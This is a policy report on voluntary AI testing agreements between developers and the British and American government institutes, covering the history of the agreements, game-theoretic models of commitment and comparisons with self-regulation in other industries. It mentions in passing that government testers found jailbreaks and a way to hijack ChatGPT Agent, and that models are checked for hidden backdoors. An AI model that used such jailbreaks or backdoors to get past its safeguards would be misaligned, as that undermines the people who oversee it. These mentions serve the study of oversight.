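# Voluntary cooperation between AI developers and governments on reducing model risks, and whether it constrains developers

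## Who works with whom, and what is in dispute

AI developers that cooperate voluntarily with governments give government specialists access to their models by agreement rather than under a statute. The specialists look for dangerous abilities and weak protections before or after a model's public release. Most of this work goes through two bodies, one British and one American, and focuses on a few dangers, chiefly hacking, weapons of mass destruction and how easily users can get around a model's restrictions.

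A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. A safeguard is a measure that keeps a model from giving dangerous help or taking harmful actions. Many safeguards rely on a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find ways past its safeguards. In pre-release testing, outsiders examine a model before the public can use it.

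The promises take two main forms. In a voluntary commitment, a company promises something the law doesn't require, and breaking the promise carries no penalty of its own. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of how two parties intend to work together, and it usually can't be enforced in court.

### The two testing bodies

The British body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Several of its leaders come from the companies whose models it examines, including its chief technology officer, who used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

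Ministers gave UK AISI no power over releases, so the developer decides what happens after a test. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says that the institute "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe and will bear no responsibility for release decisions.

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*,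 the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for hidden backdoors. Alongside this testing, it represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

### What each side wants

Developers employ capable security researchers but lack secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, an examiner has to know which details matter, and much of that information is classified. Anthropic gave this as its reason for turning to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains that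 the subject's sensitivity makes such risks hard for a private firm to evaluate alone. It also describes a classifier that the company and the agency built together to separate worrying conversations about nuclear matters from harmless ones. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which announced the company's agreements with both testing bodies, makes the same case for national-security testing in general, stating that the necessary expertise is "uniquely held" by such institutions and the agencies they work with.

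The British government had also made this argument in its founding paper for UK AISI, writing that only governments can run evaluations on national-security questions because these require very sensitive knowledge. The government also complained that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard and no way for outsiders to verify the results. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what companies could tell one another. UK AISI was meant to be a trusted intermediary between companies and an early warning system for the government.

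Access for these purposes goes well beyond what a customer gets. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 announcement that widened the American programme. Examiners need these models because, if a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, they cannot find out how much it could tell a user who got past the refusal. Specialists from across the government may join these evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

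Developers also have legitimate commercial reasons to cooperate. Microsoft wrote of building "trust and confidence" in advanced AI, and OpenAI, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), listed increased adoption of AI among the results of the joint work. Because a company may find cooperation worthwhile even if it never expects to give anything up, the fact that companies signed up is weak evidence of how much the arrangement limits them.

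### From July 2023 to November 2026

Leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI followed that autumn, and the US AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023, according to *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), a notice from ANSI, the American standards federation. That same month, Britain launched its own AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, at the Bletchley Park summit. It grew out of an existing government unit, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and by February 2024 it had reported that pre-release testing had begun.

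On August 29, 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced formal memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive access to major new models from each company before and after their public release. It also planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British partner.

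In 2025, Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes and changed their emphasis. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into CAISI, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented as a "pro-innovation, pro-science" successor. Both governments continued to test models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to lead national-security assessments of models, and in September OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of weaknesses that government testers had found in their systems.

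On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced a second round of agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The announcement followed Anthropic's unveiling of Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed American officials, as Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported. The older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memorandums, a government spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* said that every major American frontier developer was now participating, though the five companies it counted do not include Meta.

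Other federal measures then joined voluntary testing. An executive order of June 2, 2026 introduced the "covered frontier model", a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and in August the White House presented a classified cybersecurity review for frontier models. In late September technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. On October 12 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials were to move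 to the White House. By November 8 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

### What it means to constrain a developer

Cooperation constrains a developer if it leads the developer to do, delay or give up something when it would otherwise have chosen differently. Cooperation can have at least three quite different effects, but much public discussion of these agreements leaves out what the developer would have done anyway and treats any result as a sign that it is under some control.

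One benefit of cooperation is that officials who examine an unreleased model learn what it can do before the public does. CAISI has evaluated some state-of-the-art models before their release. Early knowledge is useful even if the developer changes nothing, because the government can warn hospitals and power companies or prepare its own defences.

Cooperation can also improve safeguards. In 2025 CAISI's researchers found a way to take control of computer systems that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent could access, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute gives better-informed governments and stronger protections as the two purposes of its work with companies.

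The remaining effect is that a company decides differently than it otherwise would have, for example by delaying a launch, withholding a feature, restricting who may use a model or stopping a training run. UK AISI comes close to claiming this effect when it writes that its access lets it "support" companies' safety-related decisions, but that could include decisions the companies had already made.

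A hypothetical case shows the difference between informing a government, improving a safeguard and getting a developer to give up something it wanted. Suppose that a week before a launch, government testers discover that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent. When they tell their ministers, the government has learned something. If the developer retrains its classifier over the weekend and launches on the planned day, a safeguard has improved, but the developer has given up nothing it wanted. Suppose instead that the repair takes two months and a competitor is about to release a similar product. If the developer waits, and would have launched on time without the testers, it has given up something it wanted.

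Only a changed decision shows constraint in the full sense. A developer that repairs a flaw reported by a tester is constrained in a loose sense, since it does something it would not have done in ignorance, but the report helps it towards a goal it already had. A company that sells software to banks, for example, already wants that software to be secure. The promises matter most where safety conflicts with the company's other interests, because where the two agree the company has reason enough to act without having promised anything.

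It is also the hardest effect to observe, because nobody sees the launch that would have happened without the test. A developer that delays a model after a government evaluation may have already planned to because of its own findings, and one that never delays may have had nothing serious to fix. Good evidence would include a release plan from before the test, a visible loss to the developer, or a comparison with a similar company outside the arrangement, but the public record seldom contains any of these. The first effect can also constrain developers indirectly, if what officials learn persuades them to make rules. The day before the agreements of May 2026, the Trump administration was reported to be considering a mandatory pre-release review, with Mythos as the catalyst.

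### Four positions

The participants say that cooperation makes products safer. OpenAI wrote that its work with the two bodies "led to meaningful improvements in the security" of some very widely used AI systems. Anthropic's account from the same day, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), credits government testers with finding a jailbreak so effective that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single vulnerability. Microsoft expects progress in evaluation to yield "safer, more secure products for our customers". NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports "concrete security improvements" from CAISI's research and refers readers to the two companies' posts for the details. All four statements concern better safeguards, and none claims that a government body persuaded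 a company not to release a model.

Critics outside the arrangement say that cooperation on these terms leaves the companies to police themselves. Amos Toh, a senior counsel at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that such self-policing, while the government's role in testing stays unclear, weakens independent checks on systems that can do real harm. He also said that decisions of "immense public consequence" should be explained in public, "and that's not happening". Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also being encouraged to set up internal evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. The Associated Press added that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dismiss them.

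Others accept the testing but want it backed by law. When Lutnick created CAISI, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed its focus on security. He said in the group's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that lawmakers now needed to make sure it had "sufficient resources and authority" for its mission. Authority could mean anything from a secure legal footing to a power to demand access, and Carson did not say that promises are worthless without a statute. Some members of Congress have drafted modest bills that would write CAISI into law, but none had passed as of May 2026. The Associated Press's example of stronger legal backing is car safety, where federal researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards that manufacturers must meet. On this view, a developer will keep a promise only while it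 is convenient, so only a legal duty would still bind a developer that changed its mind.

The last group fears the opposite, that the arrangement is voluntary in name only and gives officials power over companies they dislike. Lutnick voiced a version of this when he remade the American institute. According to the department's announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, national security had for too long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This complaint rests on the assumption that the institute had been limiting companies, though it had no regulatory powers.

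A year later, the same worry arose about Lutnick's own administration. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, described Washington as singling out Anthropic to show what the government can do to a developer. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, after Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), US senators raised more procedural objections to the classified review, asking which agencies would decide that a model is a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They also argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push businesses and governments towards Chinese ones.

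## When voluntary programmes bind: theory and the record of other industries

Companies often keep promises that no court would enforce, usually because someone else can punish them for breaking their word. Game theorists have worked out when that threat should be strong enough to work, and researchers have been able to study attempts at self-regulation by chemical makers, food and drink companies and nuclear operators.

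### Why a company might keep its word

Reputation is the most familiar reason. A developer that breaks a public promise about safety may lose the trust of customers, investors and officials. Repeated dealings strengthen the effect, since a bank that buys access to a model this year will decide next year whether to renew. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a game-theoretic study, models users who deal repeatedly with the same developers and adjust their trust to past performance. In the model, safe systems cost developers extra, but strong punishment for unsafe work makes safe development more attractive in the long run. Weak enforcement lets unsafe development persist or even take over.

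Business partners and employees can put pressure on a company too. An insurer can raise a premium or refuse cover, and a large customer can buy elsewhere. Researchers who joined a company because of its promises can leave for a competitor, and they are also best placed to reveal a breach. In 2024 the news site Vox uncovered contract terms that barred departing OpenAI employees from disparaging the company, and OpenAI removed the terms after the coverage. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) cite the episode in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* as an example of what press attention can do without a regulator.

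Governments can also threaten to legislate if companies don't keep their promises. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe regulators in Japan and Europe who threaten stricter rules to draw firms into voluntary programmes. Mexico's Clean Industry Program instead rewards firms with a certificate of cleanliness, which in effect lets them delay inspections and possible fines.

The threat of a new law can fail to restrain individual companies because the law would bind the whole industry, including companies that behaved well. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on the industry collectively rather than on individual firms. Each company can therefore leave restraint to the others and hope that the law is never passed. The threat should work best where there are so few companies that one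 firm's misconduct alone could prompt the law, and where the government seems willing to pass it.

### The incentive condition

Whatever form the penalty takes, a self-interested company keeps a promise when

gain from breaking it < chance of detection × loss if detected.

Suppose a company could earn an extra 100 by skipping a promised round of safety tests and launching early, but would lose 300 in contracts if it were caught. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is only 60, so the company would profit on average by breaking its promise. Keeping the promise becomes the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. A heavier penalty can make up for poor detection, but at 20% the loss would have to exceed 500. If the company would have run the tests anyway, it gains nothing by skipping them and would keep the promise even if nobody checked.

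Outsiders detect a breach only if they learn what the developer did and recognise that it broke the promise. If they have a 50% chance of hearing about the skipped tests, and a 40% chance of then agreeing that the promise required them, the chance of detection is 20%. Vague wording therefore weakens a promise in the same way as secrecy does, by making a breach less likely to be detected.

A company has more to gain from breaking its promise when a competitor has made none. Suppose the competitor is about to release a similar product, and waiting for the tests would now cost the company customers worth 80 as well as the original 100. The gain from breaking the promise rises to 180, and the chance of detection must exceed 60% to deter the company, so 50% is no longer enough. If the gain exceeded 300, even certain detection would not deter it. The company may also lose less if it is caught,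 since customers angry about a broken promise have less reason to switch to a supplier that never made one.

Timing also matters, because a company usually gains from breaking a commitment before it suffers any loss. It will give the later loss less weight if it believes the next model will decide who dominates the market than if it expects to serve the same customers for decades.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues built a model in which the press detects unsafe developers. Users can trust every developer, trust none, follow a free source that is no more accurate than chance, or pay for a source that investigates. If every user followed a source that is right with probability q, safe developers would win a share q of the customers and unsafe ones a share 1 − q. It follows from the model's payoffs that safety would then be more profitable only if it cost less than (2q − 1) times the value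 of being adopted. That limit is zero when the source is no better than chance, and 0.32 when it is 90% accurate and the value of adoption is 0.4. In the full model, where some users never check, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that cooperation broke down at a cost of about 0.25.

Even good reporting didn't produce lasting safety in the model. Once most developers were safe, users stopped paying for information and trusted everyone. Unsafe developers then exploited that trust, which made investigation worthwhile again. Of more than a million starting mixtures of strategies, 38.6% ended with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to adopt. The model counts only harm to the person using the product. Customers have a direct reason to avoid a chatbot that leaks their conversations, but much less reason to avoid one that might help a stranger make a weapon.

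### Promises in a race

The Anh Han of Teesside University and co-authors have studied the problem of the uncommitted rival using evolutionary game theory, which models populations of players who tend to copy the strategies that earn most. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) starts with two developers racing towards a large prize. Safe work costs money and moves a developer forward one step per round, while unsafe work costs nothing and, in the main example, moves it 1.5 steps. A developer that wins by unsafe work risks a disaster that would wipe out everything it has earned.

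With their figures and a 60% risk of disaster, two safe developers earn about 51 points each per round and two unsafe ones about 31. An unsafe developer racing against a safe one can expect about 61, while the safe one gets less than 1. Each developer therefore does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, so both end up with about 31 points instead of 51. This is the prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of a conflict between individual and common interests.

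The conflict arises only when the risk of disaster is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of unsafe work. If s is 1.5, that range is about 33% to 78%. Below the range, developers as a group do better by taking the risk. Above it, disaster is so likely that a selfish developer will tend to work safely even without promising to.

Han and colleagues then let the two developers agree in advance to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. A developer that refuses may take risks openly without penalty, but one that signs and cheats can lose speed. In one version of the model, the other developer may punish the cheat but loses some speed by doing so. In another, an outside institution punishes the cheat. In the main example, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5.

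The agreements worked well in this setting. In the lower part of the conflict range, developers that signed, worked safely and punished cheats came to dominate, and at higher risks most developers worked safely without signing. At low risk, developers that openly took risks won out, which Han and colleagues count as a success because innovation is worth the danger there. However, when punishing greatly reduced the punisher's own payoff, some developers signed and then cheated. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), an earlier paper in this line of work, had modelled punishment for unsafe developers whether or not they had promised anything. Han and colleagues object that such punishment also suppresses useful risk-taking.

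Joining is voluntary in this model, but a signatory that cheats risks a penalty, and Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to secure compliance. The pledges that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 were not backed by penalties or contracts, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor them either. The model therefore supports binding agreements that companies are free to refuse, rather than unenforced pledges.

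Its other assumptions also favour the agreements. It assumes that cheating is always detected and that there are only two developers, although the authors expect similar results with more. It also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. This leaves out harm to the public, so a risk acceptable to the developers could be far too high for everyone else. Rivals would also find it difficult to punish cheating in practice, because competition law often limits how far companies can penalise one another for breaking a joint agreement.

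A company that expects its rival to cheat may even prefer a law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies that both invest in producing an AI system, and proves that a legal minimum for safety can raise both companies' returns and make the product safer. The law lets each company rely on the other's investment, and both would pay something for that assurance. The proof shows only that such cases exist. The paper also finds that regulation can leave the technology and its makers worse off.

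*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the race with human participants. In each round, paired players chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that also paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

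The experimenters' advance predictions failed. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those who faced 60%, and a person's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The experimenters then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants, and found that people were more likely to play unsafe just after their opponent had. In the fullest statistical model, for someone who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just played unsafe. Participants who fell behind also played unsafe more often, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another.

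A new experiment is needed to confirm these patterns. Every pair raced under the same rules, so the experiment did not test what would happen with less competition. The results fit the claim in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, that when one lab weakens its safety standards, the others face market incentives to follow. Han is an author of the commitment model, the press model and the experiment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

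### Chemical companies and their emissions

The best-studied promise without penalties comes from the American chemical industry. In the 1980s, every chemical company's reputation suffered from a few well-publicised disasters, above all the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they appear in industries that citizens and governments see as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking self-control.

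The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels. For example, a company had to reduce waste continuously but chose its own target. A programme to save office paper could have satisfied the rule. Each company graded its own progress once a year. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

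Scholars disagreed about whether such a scheme could work. Optimists expected shame to work where fines could not, because chief executives would not want to look like laggards in front of one another. They also expected members to absorb new values and learn from each other. Pessimists expected dirty companies to join to hide among clean ones, which economists call adverse selection. They also expected members to adopt the code on paper but skip the expensive work, a form of moral hazard.

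*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested these expectations with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Of the firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 did in 1996.

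The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but members did not lead the improvement. Firm-level estimates show that after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants in their sector. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, that gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms had joined or left in those years. They were therefore cautious about concluding that membership had slowed improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

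The result has other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. Responsible Care also covered accidents, transport and relations with neighbours, none of which the study measured. The programme may also have led non-members to improve, for instance if campaigners turned their attention to them, and the comparison would then hide a real benefit.

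The industry later tightened the scheme. Responding to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party checks. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry had been cleaning itself up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

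From 1991 to 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a voluntary programme called 33/50, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* explains that companies could cut releases of any of the chemicals into air, land or water, and that joining did not change their legal duties. The EPA measured the cuts from 1988, so some of the progress towards the targets came before the programme began.

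Researchers still disagree about what 33/50 achieved. Innes and Sam (2008) report that a 1999 evaluation credited it with significant reductions, but that Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappears once the analysis allows for changes over time. Emissions were falling anyway, and participants may have followed the trend. In their later study, Vidovic and Khanna looked only at plants whose parent companies had joined, and again found little evidence that participation had lowered releases. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* reached the opposite conclusion from data for 1988 to 1995. Participating plants cut their releases significantly faster than others, though the effect looked smaller when the analysis measured participation by firm. One explanation is that a company with ten plants may have enrolled only three, and counting all ten as participants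 would dilute the measured effect. Because the last two studies both used plant-level data and still disagree, 33/50 is weak evidence in either direction.

### Food and drink companies in England

Evaluators of the Public Health Responsibility Deal tried to find out what companies had planned before they signed, which none of the pollution studies did. The British government launched this partnership in England in 2011, and 776 organisations eventually joined. They signed pledges on alcohol, food, physical activity and health at work, and submitted plans for carrying them out. Andrew Lansley, then health secretary, promised "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation".

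*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) summarises an independent evaluation that ran from 2012 to 2015. The evaluators asked whether signatories would have taken the actions they reported without each pledge. The deal had probably brought about only 11% of the actions on alcohol, 15% on physical activity and 7% on health at work. The highest share was for food, where the deal might have encouraged 26% of the actions. One business participant guessed that 99% of the pledges would be "what people are doing, anyway".

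These percentages are judgements. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Getting England to be more physically active*, worked from signatories' published plans and progress reports, which may not show when a company made a decision. The evaluators had no baseline from before the deal and no suitable comparison group. Interviews support their reading, though, since some participants said openly that they had chosen pledges they were already delivering.

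The companies' influence over the pledges helps explain the result. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the steering group and 11 of the 15 on the alcohol network. Signatories preferred to give consumers information, which has little effect on what people eat and drink, and avoided the measures with the best evidence, such as higher prices and limits on marketing. Knai and colleagues also found that companies joined mainly for corporate social responsibility and reputation, and less often to prevent regulation.

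Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign the alcohol agreement. According to *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*, they objected to the industry's conflicts of interest and to weak policies, and nobody had made clear what would happen if companies failed to deliver. Coverage was also a problem. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* reports that 78 participants joined the 2012 pledge to reduce salt while several large companies stayed out, and that each of the salt pledges for caterers had between 9 and 15 participants. Some of the companies that cut salt were therefore competing with others that had made no pledge.

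### Nuclear operators

American nuclear power companies supervise one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. INPO had a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice INPO gave the commission its assessment of a member. The commission could then inspect, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

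Every part of the incentive condition favoured compliance. Government regulation limited competition between the companies, so an operator had less to gain from not complying. INPO assessed its members, which made violations more likely to be detected, and a shutdown is a very large loss. The group was also smaller than the chemical association, so one operator could less easily rely on the others' good behaviour.

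Because all these advantages came together, we can't tell from this case which mattered most. Rees studied one institution and had no similar group of operators without an INPO to compare it with. Serious nuclear accidents are also so rare that only a long period without one would be meaningful evidence.

### Who joins, and how far the comparison with AI goes

Companies choose whether to join these programmes, and those that join already differ from those that don't. King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than non-members, and polluted more than expected for their size and sector. A simple comparison of emissions would have made the programme appear responsible for pollution levels that members already had when they joined.

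Comparing rates of improvement removes that error but can introduce another. A plant that had an unusually bad year will probably do better the next, whether or not it has joined a programme, so a programme that attracts poor performers can look effective by chance. King and Lenox therefore allowed for each firm's starting position. A programme that attracts the most careful companies also looks more effective than it is, because it gets credit for care they would have taken anyway. A threat of regulation complicates the comparison further, because it puts pressure on members and non-members alike. Both may improve, and the gap between them may stay at zero even if the threat is working.

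The problem is worse for AI because most leading American developers have joined the government testing arrangements, leaving almost no comparison group. The method used in England is more promising, but it would require internal plans that developers seldom publish.

The data on AI are also much poorer. American law requires factories to report their emissions of listed chemicals every year, so King and Lenox had data from before Responsible Care existed. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. The danger from an AI model can't be measured by weight, as emissions can, and the harms that worry governments most are, like large chemical accidents, too rare to show whether one developer is more careful than another.

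Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few, and UK AISI and its American counterpart have outside experts who examine the product themselves, which Responsible Care lacked. But competition and the lack of enforcement power make a voluntary programme less likely to bind AI developers. The nuclear companies had little to gain from getting ahead of one another and a regulator that could close a plant, while AI developers race to release their models and the testers have no power to stop them.

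### Conditions that the record supports

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King lists what effective programmes have in common. They use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. Clear, impartial evaluation of compliance also appears necessary, and the more successful programmes often use third parties for it. They also have forums where members can negotiate new rules as circumstances change.

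Of the conditions that might make a voluntary programme bind, the combination of an informed outsider and a real penalty has the most support. The nuclear operators had both, while Responsible Care had neither in the years King and Lenox studied, and its members improved no faster than other firms. King and Lenox present the need for outside sanctions as a hypothesis, because they studied one programme in depth and compared it with only one other.

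The Responsibility Deal suggests a further condition, that companies should not decide for themselves what to promise. Otherwise they can promise what they already do and keep every promise without changing anything. A specific target helps only if it requires something new, and the 33/50 programme shows how hard it is to tell whether it does, even with a numerical goal and public emissions data.

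A promise is also more likely to hold if it binds a company's closest rivals. This follows from the incentive condition and the race models, and the laboratory experiment gives it tentative support. None of the industry studies tested whether members broke their promises because a competitor had not joined the programme.

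## What the agreements and pledges say

Anyone can read the British government's memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the executive order of June 2, 2026, and the three sets of pledges from 2023, 2024 and September 2026. The US government has not published the agreements under which CAISI tests unreleased models, or the testing framework that federal agencies completed in August 2026. Outsiders know these only through announcements, letters and press reports, which tend to describe an agreement's purpose but not its exceptions.

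### The American testing agreements

NIST's August 2024 notice describes the memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic in only a few sentences. Besides access and feedback, NIST announces joint research on evaluating models' capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. On access, NIST says only that each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive major new models.

This wording leaves unclear what companies are obliged to do. A framework for receiving access could require a company to hand over every important model a month before launch, or it could only set out a procedure for when a company chooses to share one. The notice also doesn't define a major new model, so an outsider can't tell whether a company must submit an upgrade that keeps the old name but is much better at hacking. The institute will give feedback, but the notice doesn't specify what a company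 will do with it.

When CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST disclosed that the center had also renegotiated its two older agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. The stated purpose in 2024 was safe and trustworthy AI. The 2026 notice concentrates on national security and adds that the agreements give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". The notice has only one phrase about what happens after a test, which is that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". This leaves the developer to decide whether to improve anything.

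CAISI drafted the agreements to be flexible so that it could respond quickly to advances in AI. Examiners need some flexibility, because a test designed for last year's models may be too easy for this year's. But flexible terms also make a breach harder to recognise. Neither notice states how long before launch a developer must deliver a model, how long the examiners may keep it, whether they may publish their findings or how either side can end the agreement. If a developer delivered a model two days before launch, outsiders who knew the dates still could not tell whether it had breached the agreement.

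### The British memorandums

Britain published memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes UK AISI, is the government party to all three, and they mostly concern economic and scientific uses of AI. Anthropic's is mainly about AI in public services. OpenAI's also covers possible investment in British data centres. In its memorandum, Google DeepMind offers British scientists early access to some of its research tools.

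A smaller part of the agreements covers security. OpenAI and the government agreed to extend their sharing of technical information about capabilities and security risks through UK AISI. Google DeepMind agreed to do joint safety research with the institute, on subjects such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and to share models, data and ideas for that research.

None of the three is legally binding, and none sets a deadline before launch for the company to supply a model. UK AISI does test unreleased models, but these documents don't include the detailed terms of that access, such as what developers must provide to the testers.

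### The executive order, step by step

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order of June 2, is the fullest public account of how the US government means to examine a model before release. It gave three departments 60 days to set up the process: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order never mentions CAISI. The order sets no deadline for developers.

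First, the departments build a set of classified tests that measure how well a model can hack. They may share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The NSA's director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. Read literally, the order leaves "the Federal Government" to decide whether a particular model meets that threshold, but Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, takes that to be the director's decision too. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but hacked poorly would never become a covered frontier model, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

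A developer can then ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The order describes what developers "would be able to" do under the framework, so a company that never asks does not violate the order.

If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". These organisations receive a powerful model ahead of the public so they can repair their own systems before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic was already releasing Mythos this way to a small group that included banks and big technology companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the company added another 150 organisations on the day Trump signed the order.

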